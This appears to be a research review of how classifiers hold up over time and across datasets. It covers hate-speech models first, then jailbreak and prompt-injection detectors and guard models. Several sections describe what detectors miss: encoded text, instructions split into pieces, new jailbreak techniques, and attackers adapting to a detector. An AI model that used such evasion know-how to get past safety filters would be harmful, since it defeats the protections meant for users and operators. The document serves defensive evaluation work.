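With so few authors, a classifier can do well by recognising a person's style or favourite subject. Arango and colleagues calculate that a rule which identified just two users, and called everyone else harmless, would have a macro F1 of 87%. (Their own percentages give me something nearer 84%, which is still very good for a rule that knows nothing about hate speech.)

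They then re-ran two methods with published F1 scores of 93% and 94%, one by Pinkesh Badjatiya and colleagues and one by Sweta Agrawal and Amit Awekar. Both had a more basic error. Badjatiya's group had learned its numerical representations of words from the whole labelled dataset, including the test tweets. Agrawal and Awekar had put three copies of every hateful tweet in the data before splitting it. If a tenth of the data goes into the test set, 99% of the hateful test tweets have an identical copy in the training set.

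| Test | Badjatiya's method | Agrawal and Awekar's method |
|---|---|---|
| Original procedure, repeated | 93.1 | 94.5 |
| Error corrected, authors still shared | 73.1 | 79.6 |
| No author in both training and test | 43.9 | 34.9 |
| Trained on all the Waseem data, tested on another Twitter dataset | 47.5 | 47.2 |

The drop from the second row to the third can't be attributed solely to removing shared authors, because the second row scores three classes (racist, sexist and neither) and the third scores two. The mix of tweets also differs. Hateful tweets make up about a third of the data, while their shares of the three test sets behind the third row are 33%, 59% and 66%. Recall is a safer comparison. With shared authors, Badjatiya's method correctly labelled 64% of the racist tweets and 48% of the sexist ones. Without them, it caught 15% of the hateful tweets. The other method's recall fell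 from about 80% to 3.5%.

The effect is very large, but it comes from very few people. In two of the three splits, one prolific author of sexist tweets moved into the test set and probably wrote most of its hateful tweets. Those two splits are close to tests on a single family, like the Neurlux test on 346 related files, and other authors might have been easier or harder to detect.

Arango and colleagues also tried to repair the dataset by allowing at most 250 tweets per user in each class and adding hateful tweets from a second dataset. With authors still separated, the two methods then scored 78.4 and 75.8. This apparent full recovery could be misleading because nearly half of the hateful examples came from the second dataset, which supplied no harmless ones. As with the Android apps from different stores, a classifier could score well by recognising the source.

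The repaired data also improved results on the outside dataset, where F1 for hateful tweets rose from 21% to 53% for Badjatiya's method and from 22% to 62% for the other method. Since 42% of the tweets in that dataset are hateful, flagging every tweet would give an F1 of 59%. Most of the improvement came from the classifiers flagging far more tweets.

### Could authors explain the drop over time?

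Jin and colleagues don't keep authors separate between the training and test sets, so their random split of the Waseem data benefits from author overlap. Their chronological split may benefit too, depending on when the prolific authors were active. If those authors tweeted steadily throughout, their tweets are in both sets under either split, and overlap explains little of the drop. If they had stopped by March 2015, the chronological test set contains only other people's tweets, and the loss of overlap could explain more of the drop.

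The published figures put a limit on the second possibility. Applying Wiegand's percentages to the original counts, three authors wrote about 81% of the hateful tweets. Suppose the classifier caught every one of their tweets in the random test set. To reach its overall recall of 84%, it needed to catch only 16% of everyone else's:

0.81 × 100% + 0.19 × 16% = 84%

If none of the three had tweeted in the test period, recall would have fallen to 16%. Measured recall was 40.2%, so author overlap could account for the whole drop. Arango and colleagues estimate that two users wrote 65% of the hateful tweets. With that estimate, the same calculation gives a recall of 54%, and overlap could explain about two-thirds of the drop.

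These are upper limits, and the true values are probably lower. Some evidence suggests that at least one author dropped out. "Islam", "religion" and "prophet" are among the ten words most associated with abuse in the training tweets, but no such word is in the top ten for the test tweets. Nearly all the racist tweets came from one person, so that person probably wrote mostly before the test period. Losing that author alone could lower recall to about 75%. Beyond that, I can't separate a change of topic from a change of author using this data, because each prolific author tended to stick to one topic. I would not use the 16.93 points to estimate how fast abusive language changes.

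### Testing on somebody else's dataset

Wiegand and colleagues provide the clearest comparison between sources. They trained the same simple text classifier on each of six abuse datasets and tested it on the other five. The table gives macro F1 for each test set, first with training data from the same dataset (ten-fold cross-validation) and then with the training datasets that gave the best and worst results among the other five.

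| Test set | Same dataset | Best other dataset | Worst other dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle (Wikipedia comments) | 88.2 | 84.7 | 54.8 |
| Founta (Twitter) | 87.3 | 85.8 | 55.7 |
| Razavi (mixed sources) | 83.3 | 76.2 | 49.3 |
| Warner (mixed sources) | 71.8 | 66.1 | 55.7 |
| Waseem (Twitter) | 80.5 | 64.8 | 59.2 |
| Kumar (Facebook) | 70.4 | 62.5 | 52.9 |

A classifier can move to a new platform with little loss in performance. One trained on Wikipedia comments did almost as well on the Founta tweets as one trained on those tweets. The gap was largest on the Waseem data, where even the best outside training data left a classifier 15.7 points behind one trained on the Waseem data itself, about twice the next largest gap.

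Wiegand and colleagues attribute this to how researchers chose the posts. For the Kaggle, Founta and Razavi datasets, researchers started from something like a random sample and then added likely abuse. Most of the abuse in these datasets is explicit, and people use similar insults on different platforms. For the other three, researchers picked topics or search terms and ended up with more abuse that uses no abusive words. Classifiers trained on such data learn to recognize the topics rather than the abuse. The Waseem data contains many sexist tweets about female football commentators, so Wiegand and colleagues collected 500 random tweets that mentioned football or sport. A classifier trained on the Waseem data flagged 70% of them, although at most 5% were abusive.

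Different labelling rules must account for some of the losses too. Wiegand and colleagues merged each dataset's categories into "abuse" and "no abuse" to make the labels comparable. The merged labels still don't match for the Waseem data, where an insult that is neither racist nor sexist counts as no abuse. If a classifier trained on Founta's broader definition flagged such an insult, that would count as an error.

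Training on the Warner dataset gave the worst result in four of five cases. The dataset is small, with only about 490 abusive posts, which may be part of the reason. Training on several datasets at once, as researchers have done with prompt classifiers, would reduce that problem.

Even pooled datasets may draw most of their authors from a few countries. *From Languages to Geographies* (2024) reports that in public Twitter hate-speech datasets, most English-speaking authors are from the United States and Britain, most Arabic-speaking authors are from Jordan, and most Spanish-speaking authors are from Spain and Chile.

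### When the right label changes

The right label for a post can also change over time, because words change their meaning. "Gammon", a kind of ham, became an insult in British politics. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to show how meaning, topic and tone can all shift together. A classifier that learned the old meaning will miss the insult, and a chronological split can reveal this.

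Norms also change, and the right label for a sentence can change with them. Some terms for Asian people became more offensive during the coronavirus pandemic, while some groups have reclaimed slurs once used against them. A chronological split usually can't detect this kind of change. When a team labels a whole dataset at once, it judges old and new posts by the norms of that moment. We can therefore learn almost nothing about changing norms from the losses Jin and colleagues found. To measure the effect of those changes, researchers would need to relabel old posts or keep the labels people gave at the time, as *Today's Cat Is Tomorrow's Dog* proposes for vulnerable code.

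People also disagree about labels at any one time, and this can look like change over time. Waseem and Hovy asked an outside annotator to review their labels. Overall agreement was high, at 0.84 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but 85% of the disagreements were about sexism. Both disputed tweets they quote are about *My Kitchen Rules*. One complains about lemon tarts, and the reviewer didn't consider it sexist. Since tweets about the show are concentrated in the chronological test set, some of RoBERTa's "misses" there may be tweets that many people would call harmless.

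### Language models as moderators

BERT dates from 2018 and RoBERTa from 2019, and the results above are mostly of historical interest. A company can now ask a general-purpose language model whether a post is hateful. Such a model hasn't learned the quirks of one small dataset, so a random split doesn't inflate its score in the usual way. It may still do worse on posts from some years than on others.

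Di Bonaventura and colleagues tested 20 language models and moderation tools on 3,000 Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. F1 on hateful posts fell over the period for most of them, including the strongest, GPT-4o, which dropped from 0.76 to 0.60. The researchers conclude that the models do not adapt to changes in language.

I don't think the figures support that for GPT-4o. One small model in the study, FLAN-T5-small, had an F1 of zero on hateful posts in every year, which suggests that it called everything harmless. Its score on harmless posts then reveals how many there were, and it implies that the hateful share fell from about 50% in 2017 to 29% in 2022. That alone lowers F1 on hateful posts. Combining that share with the two published F1 scores gives approximate recall and false positive rates:

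| Model | F1 on hateful posts, 2017 and 2022 | Recall, 2017 and 2022 | False positive rate, 2017 and 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.76, 0.60 | 81%, 81% | 31%, 36% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.68, 0.53 | 87%, 93% | 66%, 67% |
| Perspective API (Google) | 0.49, 0.44 | 35%, 34% | 8%, 8% |
| FLAN-T5-XL | 0.75, 0.56 | 74%, 66% | 23%, 30% |

GPT-4o caught about the same share of hateful posts in both years and raised slightly more false alarms in the later year. Perspective hardly changed, and only FLAN-T5-XL got clearly worse on both measures. Most of the fall in GPT-4o's F1 comes from the change in the share of posts that were hateful, although the estimates could be off by a couple of points because the researchers left out answers that didn't follow the instructions. GPT-4o's training data also runs to October 2023, later than every post in the test, so the results don't show how it handles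 language newer than its training data.

In a second experiment, Di Bonaventura and colleagues tested new words directly, using 341 pairs of sentences in which the second replaced one word with a recent coinage, such as "doomscrolling", while keeping the meaning. GPT-4o classified the two sentences differently in 9.4% of the pairs and Perspective in 2.9%. Six of the 20 models did so in more than 10%. The correct label was the same for both sentences, so these are real inconsistencies. It is less clear whether the novelty of the word caused them, because the experiment didn't test familiar synonyms for comparison, and rewording alone can change a model's answer.

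GPT-4o is now several generations old, and there seems to be no similar test of current models on abusive posts from different periods. The nearest evidence comes from other tasks. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) ran two versions of GPT-5.6 on test items from different years. On later items, both versions were worse at predicting which papers a scientific article cites but better at answering questions about the news, so newer material isn't always harder for the same model.

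They also tested 19 open models on 12 dated datasets, none of them about abuse. A model's score on the latest year predicted its score on the next year with about a third less error than its average over all earlier years did. If the same holds for moderation, a platform would predict a classifier's future performance better by testing it on last year's posts alone than on a large benchmark that pools a decade of posts.

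## Do jailbreak detectors do worse on later attacks?

Jailbreak detectors do worse on later attacks, but the loss was small in the most direct test so far. In *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on one month of prompts and ran it unchanged on the next nine. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. But most of those jailbreaks came from 76 recurring templates, so few were very different from the training data. When they tested two kinds of jailbreak that the data didn't contain, even a regularly retrained detector missed about nine in ten.

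### Ten months of prompts from 2023

Few collections of jailbreaks record when people used them. *SoK* (2025) introduces a very large one, with 445,752 jailbreak prompts from 48 sources, but it lists only each prompt's source and tactic, not its date. Piet and colleagues therefore built their own dataset of about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts, dated from February to December 2023. It has three parts:

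- About 3,000 jailbreaks come from JailbreakChat, a website where people posted templates and voted on them. The researchers recovered the votes from 188 archived copies of the site.
- About 900 come from JailbreakHub, an earlier collection of prompts from forums such as Reddit and Discord. The researchers relabelled it, largely by hand, because many of its "jailbreaks" weren't reusable templates.
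- The harmless prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot. The researchers looked through 1,200 prompts that had drawn apparently toxic answers and found 54 more jailbreaks.

Nobody knows how often people used each JailbreakChat template, so the researchers simulated usage by drawing ten jailbreaks for each day. On average, they imitated novices, who pick popular templates, in half the draws and experienced users, who follow trends, in the other half. A template's chance of being drawn was proportional to its net votes in the novice draws and to how fast it was gaining votes in the others. The researchers then filled each drawn template with a different harmful request, so no two prompts are identical, but the average template appears about 40 times.

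### What the fixed detector lost

The detector is a version of Llama 3.2, a language model with three billion parameters, which Piet and colleagues fine-tuned to label prompts. The table gives the share of jailbreaks it caught at two false positive rates:

| Detector | Test period | Caught at 1% | Caught at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the first month only | All nine months | 98.0% | 95.8% |
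| Trained on the first month only | Last month | 97.5% | 94.5% |
| Retrained weekly on its own labels | All nine months | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Retrained weekly on its own labels | Last month | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Retrained weekly on correct labels | All nine months | 99.8% | 99.7% |

The 5.5% miss rate applies at a false positive rate of 0.1%. At 1%, the detector missed only 2.5% of the last month's jailbreaks.

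These percentages are based on few prompts. The dataset averages about 390 jailbreaks a month, so 0.2% is roughly one missed prompt and 5.5% is about 20, which could all be copies of one or two templates. Results also varied between training runs, and the last-month figures come from a single run. Over ten runs, the margin of error was two percentage points for the fixed detector and less than a tenth of a point for the retrained ones. Retraining removed nearly all of the misses, so some decay is very likely, but its exact size is uncertain.

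The false positive rates are also easier to set in a study than in use. A rate of 0.1% allows fewer than 20 false alarms on the test data, and a company would have to choose its threshold before seeing those prompts. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) warns that a threshold set on one kind of harmless traffic may give a very different false positive rate on another.

Android detectors lost far more: DREBIN's F1 was already 0.13 below its cross-validation score in its first year of use.

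### How much could a random split have inflated the score?

Piet and colleagues don't report a score from a random split, so their experiment measures how much a detector decays over time but not how much a random split would inflate its score. No score can exceed 100%, so at a false positive rate of 0.1%, a random split could score at most 4.2 percentage points above the fixed detector's 95.8%. For a detector retrained every week, the limit is 0.3 points.

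A random split would probably come close to those limits because it would put every popular template in the training data, as in the invented prompt example. But the limits apply only to this dataset. If later attacks had been harder to catch, the chronological score would have been lower, and a random split could have inflated the score more.

### Why the real loss may be larger

The researchers assume that attackers don't know about the detector or don't try to get around it. JailbreakChat's users voted for templates that worked on chatbots, so the changes in the data come from people adapting to the chatbots' own defences. The detector's performance could decline much faster if attackers adapted their prompts to it, as malware authors do with their programs.

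The simulation also repeats each template word for word, changing only the request. In practice, people who copy a template may shorten it, translate it or combine it with another, and a detector would have to catch those versions too.

The jailbreaks and the harmless prompts also come from different sources, which is a problem. Apart from the 54 found in WildChat, every jailbreak comes from a website or forum, and nearly all have a harmful request from another dataset pasted in. The researchers had a good reason not to use JailbreakHub's harmless prompts, which came from forums devoted mostly to role-play and weren't typical of what people ask chatbots. But the detector may have learned to recognise a prompt's source, as DREBIN did with apps from different stores. Since the sources stay the same for all ten months, such a clue would keep working and hide some of the decay.

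The detector may also have been exposed to some of the templates from the test months, although without the labels, through Llama 3.2's training data. Meta released Llama 3.2 in 2024, after people had posted all these templates online.

The researchers' dating method works in the opposite direction, because it treats the day a template's votes peaked as the day it first appeared. A template that was already in use in February but peaked in June is missing from the first month's training data, which makes the later prompts look newer than they were.

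The measured loss is more likely to underestimate than overestimate the loss a detector would have in deployment. The data also leave out attacks spread over several messages and jailbreaks written for a single request, and they do not cover how jailbreaks have changed since 2023.

### How a detector can retrain on its own labels

Retraining on correct labels every week would require people to read every prompt. Self-training avoids this by using the detector's own verdicts as labels:

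1. People label the first month of prompts, and the developers train a detector on them.
2. The detector labels every prompt that arrives in the following week.
3. The developers add those prompts to the training data and treat the labels as correct.
4. They retrain the detector on everything collected so far and use it for the next week.

This sounds circular, but it can work if attacks change gradually. Suppose a detector has trained on template A. It recognises 90% of prompts from template B, a modified version of A, but only 30% from template C, a modified version of B. If B spreads first, 90% of its prompts enter the training data with the right label, and the retrained detector may then recognise most of C. If C arrives first, 70% of its prompts enter the training data as harmless. Retraining then teaches the detector to let C through. (These figures are invented.)

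Piet and colleagues found that self-training matched correct labels in their main test, but not when they changed the setup. The table shows the share of jailbreaks caught at a false positive rate of 1%, with weekly retraining:

| Model | Labelled by people at the start | No retraining | Own labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, fully fine-tuned | One month | 98.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
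| Llama 3.2, fully fine-tuned | One week | 98.0% | 97.5% | 99.8% |
| TinyLlama, a smaller model | One month | 93.5% | 94.6% | 99.7% |
| Llama 3.2, only a final layer trained | One month | 96.4% | 95.6% | 99.9% |

In two of the four cases, the detector did slightly worse after self-training than with no retraining, but those differences are too small to mean much given how much results varied between runs. The gap between the last two columns matters more. With correct labels, every version caught at least 99.7% of the later jailbreaks, so they weren't too hard for any version to detect. In self-training, three of the versions gave too many prompts the wrong label.

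With one week of starting labels, detectors that were retrained less often caught fewer attacks. At a false positive rate of 0.3%, weekly self-training caught 97.3% of attacks, monthly caught 95.6%, and every two months caught 95.5%, the same as no retraining. With a full month of starting labels, monthly retraining did as well as weekly on the last month of data.

The researchers also tried to save computing time by retraining only on the half of the prompts that the detector was least certain about, but recall fell from 99.8% to 97.8%. Retraining on the least certain apps worked well for Android malware, but in that simulation the apps came with correct labels. In self-training, the detector supplies the labels itself, and it is most likely to mislabel the prompts it is least certain about.

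### Looking at what a prompt does

Piet and colleagues propose a separate method, active monitoring, for attacks that look nothing like earlier ones. It starts with prompts that have drawn a harmful answer from the chatbot. A language model separates the reusable part of each prompt from the specific request. The system then puts ten other harmful requests, each about a different kind of harm, into the reusable part and sends the resulting prompts to a small language model. If the answers contain at least five kinds of harm, the system counts the original prompt as a jailbreak.

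The method needs no labelled jailbreaks, and it doesn't depend on wording. At a false positive rate of 1%, it caught 81.5% of the jailbreaks in the dataset and 95.9% of those that had produced a harmful answer. That is well below the self-trained detector's 99.8%, but the order reversed on two kinds of computer-generated jailbreak that were absent from the dataset:

| Attack | Caught by active monitoring | Caught by the self-trained detector |
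|---|---|---|
| First kind, 1,600 prompts | 40% | 9% |
| Second kind, 1,200 prompts | 59% | 12% |

The prompts combine 32 attack texts of the first kind and 24 of the second with 50 harmful requests, so the number of distinct attacks is small. Even so, the detector's fall from over 99% to about 10% is far larger than any change over the nine months. This test is close to a family split, and the result suggests the chronological test produced a small loss because the later months contained few new techniques.

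Some new techniques are easier to catch. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) reports a test that kept one type of jailbreak out of the training data at a time. The AUC stayed very high, but the share of missed jailbreaks rose to 8%. As with malware families, the drop in performance depends heavily on which group the researchers hold out.

Active monitoring would mainly be useful for showing analysts which jailbreaks a detector misses. By the researchers' figures, it could find about 43% of the jailbreaks that the self-trained detector let through. Analysts could then add correctly labelled examples to the training data, which self-training can't do for attacks the detector doesn't recognise. Active monitoring can't replace a detector that screens prompts, because it has to wait for the chatbot to answer.

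### A guard model in use in 2026

More recent evidence comes from Sangfor, a Chinese security company that sells a guard model. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, followed the version that Sangfor put into use on 30 March 2026. Between April and June, 15 new threats got past the model and needed a fix. The researchers describe six of them, three jailbreak techniques and three harmful topics that the model hadn't trained on. They built a test set for each, mostly from real traffic, and retrained the model on one threat after another. The F1 scores out of 100 were:

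| Threat, in order of retraining | March version | Version just before training on this threat | Version trained on this threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| First technique | 72.7 | 72.7 | 96.7 |
| First topic | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 |
| Second topic | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 |
| Third topic | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 |
| Second technique | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 |
| Third technique | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 |

Most of the March version's scores on the new threats were much lower than its scores on six public benchmarks, which ranged from 77 to 94. However, the researchers chose these threats because the model had failed on them, so the table doesn't show how much the model's performance declined across all its traffic. Most of that traffic may have been as easy as before. Several of the researchers work for Sangfor, which has an interest in showing that its update system is necessary and works well.

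The threats were also not all new, since the second technique is a form of an approach people were already using in 2023. A guard model can fail on an old attack that its developers left out of the training data, and a test based only on dates would wrongly count this failure as drift.

The middle column is the most useful because it shows how little training on some threats helped with others. Ming and colleagues retrained the model on five other threats before they reached the third technique, and its score on that technique rose only from 58.0 to 68.7. Training on the technique itself raised the score to 97.0. Frequent updates may therefore do little against a new threat until they include labelled examples of it.

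Self-training would probably have worked poorly here. On the third topic, the March version caught only 43% of harmful prompts, so self-training would have added more than half of them to the training data labeled as harmless. On the second technique, the March version caught 97% of harmful prompts but also flagged 67% of harmless ones written in the same style, and self-training would have added those false alarms as jailbreaks.

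As an alternative, *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) proposes a system that retrains only when prompts start to look unusual. When Ming and colleagues ran it on the same six threats, it never reacted to two of the three new topics, because those prompts looked like ordinary traffic.

Other researchers have worked on the alarm itself. In *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026) built two alarms to detect streams of jailbreaks that no known attack method explains. In tests that held out attack methods instead of using dated prompts, the alarms detected 46% and 65% of the unseen sources. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, reports a detection rate of 87% for simulated changes in traffic. Most of these changes replaced harmless prompts with harmful ones, and Leong notes that the test measures whether an alarm detects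 a change in scores, not whether the classifier has become less accurate.

### A year of dated prompt injections

Researchers now have better data for prompt injection than Piet and colleagues had for jailbreaks. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected injections from webpages that a browser agent (an AI system that reads and acts on webpages for a user) visited between September 2025 and September 2026. The dataset has 32,187 webpages with injections, each dated and paired with a copy that lacks the injection, so a detector can't succeed by learning which websites the attacks came from.

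The researchers sorted the injections by type, position on the page and goal, and counted how many new combinations appeared:

| Period | Distinct injections | New combinations |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 1,573 | 202 |
| October to December 2025 | 13,500 | 279 |
| January to March 2026 | 4,281 | 42 |
| April to June 2026 | 7,437 | 72 |
| July to 21 September 2026 | 3,761 | 19 |

New combinations kept appearing but were rare, with only 133 among the 15,479 distinct injections in 2026 (under 1%). A new combination can also consist entirely of familiar parts. The mix of types changed more, with the most common type's share rising from 21% in late 2025 to 35% in the third quarter of 2026. This looks more like the gradual change in the 2023 jailbreaks than a series of completely new attacks.

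Chen and colleagues' way of finding injections could make change look slower than it was. They started from pages that an existing classifier had flagged, plus a daily sample of pages that matched 25 text patterns. The dataset therefore leaves out injections that neither method recognised, which are the ones a detector would be most likely to miss.

They also trained their own detector, which reached an F1 of 98.3 on the pages' HTML code. They don't say how they chose the test pages, so we can't tell from this score how well the detector would handle later injections. They note that the dates make it possible to test this, but they don't report a test. Training on the injections from 2025 and testing on each quarter of 2026 would measure decay. Comparing those results with a random split that has the same number of training pages would show how much the 98.3 is inflated.

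## Do prompt classifiers work on datasets they were not trained on?

Prompt classifiers usually do worse on datasets they were not trained on, but the drop varies widely between datasets. Fomin (2026) tested this on 18 public datasets in *When Benchmarks Lie*. One detector's AUC fell from 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation to 0.912 on datasets kept out of its training data. Fomin, who works for the security company Zenity, concludes that standard tests overstate how well these detectors generalise. The evidence supports that conclusion, but the size of the gap is less certain.

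### Leaving out one dataset at a time

The datasets contain about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections and attempts to extract a secret password. The harmless ones include ordinary instructions to chatbots and emails from the company Enron.

Fomin's detectors are probes, which are small classifiers that take a language model's activations as input instead of the text itself. Activations are the numbers the model computes as it processes a text. The main probes multiply each activation by a weight, add up the results and convert the total into a score between 0 and 1.

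Leave-one-dataset-out testing is a source split repeated for every source. Fomin merged one very small dataset into a similar one, which left 17. For each dataset Dᵢ:

score on dataset i = M(f₋ᵢ, Dᵢ)

Here f₋ᵢ is the probe trained on every dataset except Dᵢ, and M is a measure such as accuracy. Fomin computed one overall AUC by pooling the 17 probes' scores for the prompts in their held-out datasets.

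| Model that the probe reads | AUC in five-fold cross-validation | AUC on held-out datasets | Published gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

(The rounded AUCs in the last row give a gap of 16.9.)

A shortage of training data can't explain the gap. Five-fold cross-validation trains on 80% of the prompts, while leaving out one dataset at a time trains on at least 86%.

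The overall figures hide large differences between datasets. For six datasets, Fomin could also measure accuracy on an official test set while prompts from the same dataset were in the training data. These are some of the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Dataset | Contents | Malicious share | Accuracy with the dataset in training | Accuracy with the dataset held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | Jailbreaks, injections and harmless prompts | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% |
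| Mosscap | Attempts to extract a password | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Enron | Emails | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| SafeGuard | Attacks and harmless prompts | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| AdvBench | Harmful requests | 100% | not reported | 90.8% |
| HarmBench | Harmful requests | 100% | not reported | 42.8% |
| InjecAgent | Injections in the output of software tools | 100% | not reported | 98.9% |
| BIPIA | Injections in emails, code and tables | 95% | not reported | 63.1% |

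In the Enron row, the probe wrongly flagged 17% of ordinary emails when it had not trained on any from that collection. Performance on SafeGuard barely dropped. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of harmful requests, yet the probe's detection rate on one was more than twice its rate on the other. Results also depend on the model. The InjecAgent figure is 98.9% for Llama-3.1-8B and 0% for Qwen-3.5-2B. The cross-validation scores were all above 0.99, so a developer could not have predicted these differences from them alone.

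### How a probe can learn where a prompt came from

Prompts from the same dataset tend to be similar in format, length and subject. In cross-validation, every dataset supplies both training and test prompts, so a probe can learn to recognise the dataset and infer the label from it. Similarly, a hate-speech classifier can score well by recognising a few prolific authors.

A classifier can most easily guess a prompt's label from its dataset when all of that dataset's prompts have the same label. Six of the 17 datasets are entirely malicious and five are entirely harmless, and together they contain 61% of the prompts. Based on the published dataset sizes, a rule that scored each prompt using only the malicious share of its dataset would have an AUC of 0.97 and an accuracy of 90%. An AUC of 0.996 on this collection is therefore weak evidence that a probe detects attacks.

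The activations do contain the information required for such a rule. Fomin trained another classifier to identify which dataset each prompt came from, and it was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 14% for always naming the largest dataset. This classifier used activations processed by a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses them as a much larger set of features, few of which are active at once. With the raw activations, accuracy was 89.1%.

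A probe could use this information without depending on it, so Fomin looked for features whose usefulness came from a single dataset. The test compares a feature's weight in the full probe, w, with its weight when dataset i is left out, w₋ᵢ:

retention = the smallest value of w₋ᵢ / w over all datasets i

Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0 in the full probe, 1.9 without Enron and 0.1 without jayavibhav. Its retention is 0.1 / 2.0, or 0.05, because almost all of its weight depended on jayavibhav. Fomin calls a feature a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5. By that definition, 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features (28%) were shortcuts for Llama-3.1-8B and 22 of 50 (44%) for Gemma. The share for Llama rises from 14% to 56% as the cutoff rises from 0.3 to 0.7.

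Six of Llama's 14 shortcuts depended on Mosscap, which contains nearly all the password-extraction attacks. A feature that responds to requests for a password would lose its weight when Mosscap is left out, even though it is a good sign of that attack. This is a weakness of the measure, because low retention can mean either that a feature responds to a dataset's formatting or that only one dataset contains the attack it detects.

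Removing the 14 features lowered the average AUC on the six mixed datasets only from 0.867 to 0.866. Fomin attributes this to other features carrying the same information, and he doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the gap.

### Seven remedies that failed

Fomin also tried seven ways to make probes depend less on the dataset. The first six used Llama-3.1-8B and the last used Gemma:

| Remedy | Change in accuracy on held-out datasets, in points |
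|---|---|
| Penalise the classifier if its internal features reveal the dataset | +0.4 |
| Remove the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Weight prompts from small datasets more heavily | −1.0 |
| Do the same, less strongly | −0.5 |
| Give each category of attack equal weight | −0.8 |
| Balance malicious and harmless prompts | −0.1 to 0 |
| Remove the shortcut features | +0.7 |

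The second remedy, removing the directions that identify a dataset, lowered average accuracy by 1.75 points. Removing 16 random directions had no measurable effect, so those that identify a dataset must also help to identify attacks. Results on individual datasets changed much more than the average. Accuracy rose by 21 points on LLMail, a set of injections in emails, and fell by 34 points on InjecAgent.

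We would expect this if each dataset contains mostly one kind of attack. In that case, any method that removes information about a prompt's source dataset from a probe will also remove some of what distinguishes that dataset's kind of attack. Reweighting the training prompts doesn't help much either, because it can't add kinds of attack that the training data lacks.

### Holding out a whole kind of attack

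Holding out one dataset can still leave a similar one in the training data. When Fomin held out AdvBench, the probe could learn about harmful requests from HarmBench. In an appendix, Fomin therefore reports a stricter test that holds out all the datasets in a category at once. This is the closest the study comes to a family split.

| Category | Accuracy with one dataset held out | Accuracy with the category held out |
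|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 71.1% | 44.6% |
| Jailbreaks | 70.8% | 69.8% |
| Indirect injections (planted in emails, documents or tool output) | 62.3% | 61.6% |
| Harmless prompts | 94.2% | 90.5% |

The figures in the middle column differ by up to about five points from what the main results imply, so Fomin may have used slightly different settings. The large drop for harmful requests suggests that much of the 90.8% on AdvBench came from having HarmBench in the training data.

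The one-point drop for jailbreaks is weak evidence that the probe can detect them without training on them. Fomin left out the two datasets in the jailbreak category, but jayavibhav and another mixed dataset outside that category also contain jailbreaks. If these stayed in the training data, the probe was still trained on plenty of jailbreaks. Unreliable family names cause the same problem in malware research.

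Akhi (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, generated all 5,441 prompts from templates, which gave him more control over the categories. He fine-tuned DeBERTa, a small language model, to detect injections. With a random split, its accuracy was 100%, but 70% of the test prompts began with the same 50 characters as a training prompt. Akhi then kept three kinds of attack out of training: encoded text, instructions divided into pieces, and attacks in other languages. Accuracy fell to 75.5%, compared with the 66.0% that flagging every test prompt would score.

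The errors were concentrated in the new material. When the experiment was repeated, DeBERTa caught every attack of the two main kinds it had trained on but only 18% of the encoded ones. Adding 24 examples of encoded and divided attacks to the training data raised its score on part of the test from 66.7% to 96.5%. The attacks were generated from templates, which probably made them easier to cover with 24 examples than real attacks would be. But Sangfor's guard model also improved sharply once its training data included the relevant threat.

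A detector can stay accurate on a new kind of attack. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) describes a detector for attempts to make a language model reveal its hidden instructions. Its developers held each of four attack families out of training in turn, and the detector caught 99.98% of the unseen attacks on average, with no false alarms. All these attacks have the same goal, which probably makes the unseen ones easier to recognise. The developers drew the harmless training and test prompts from the same pool, so the experiment doesn't show how often the detector would flag harmless prompts from elsewhere.

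### How much of Fomin's gap is real?

Pooling scores from different probes can lower the AUC even when every probe works well. Suppose one probe gives the malicious prompts in its held-out dataset a score of 0.4 and the harmless ones 0.1, while another gives 0.9 and 0.6. Each ranks its own dataset perfectly, with an AUC of 1. In the pooled data, malicious prompts with a score of 0.4 rank below harmless prompts with a score of 0.6. If the four groups are equally large, a quarter of the pairs of malicious and harmless prompts are in the wrong order and the AUC is 0.75.

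*Tournament Leave-pair-out Cross-validation for Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis* (2018) warns that pooling scores from separately trained classifiers can bias an AUC severely downwards. *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (2024) identifies a related cause of bias. Holding out malicious items lowers their share of the training set, which pushes the classifier towards lower scores on the held-out items. Fomin's probes were trained with equal total weight on the two classes, which should remove much of this second effect but doesn't put the 17 probes' scores on the same scale.

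Their scales seem to differ. The threshold with the best F1 was 0.01 for BIPIA and 0.73 for jayavibhav. BIPIA's threshold is low partly because 95% of its prompts are malicious, but the best threshold was also 0.01 for the deepset dataset, where only 37% are. Five-fold cross-validation also pools scores, but its five probes train on similar data, so their scales should match closely. Some of the 8.4 points is therefore probably an artefact of pooling.

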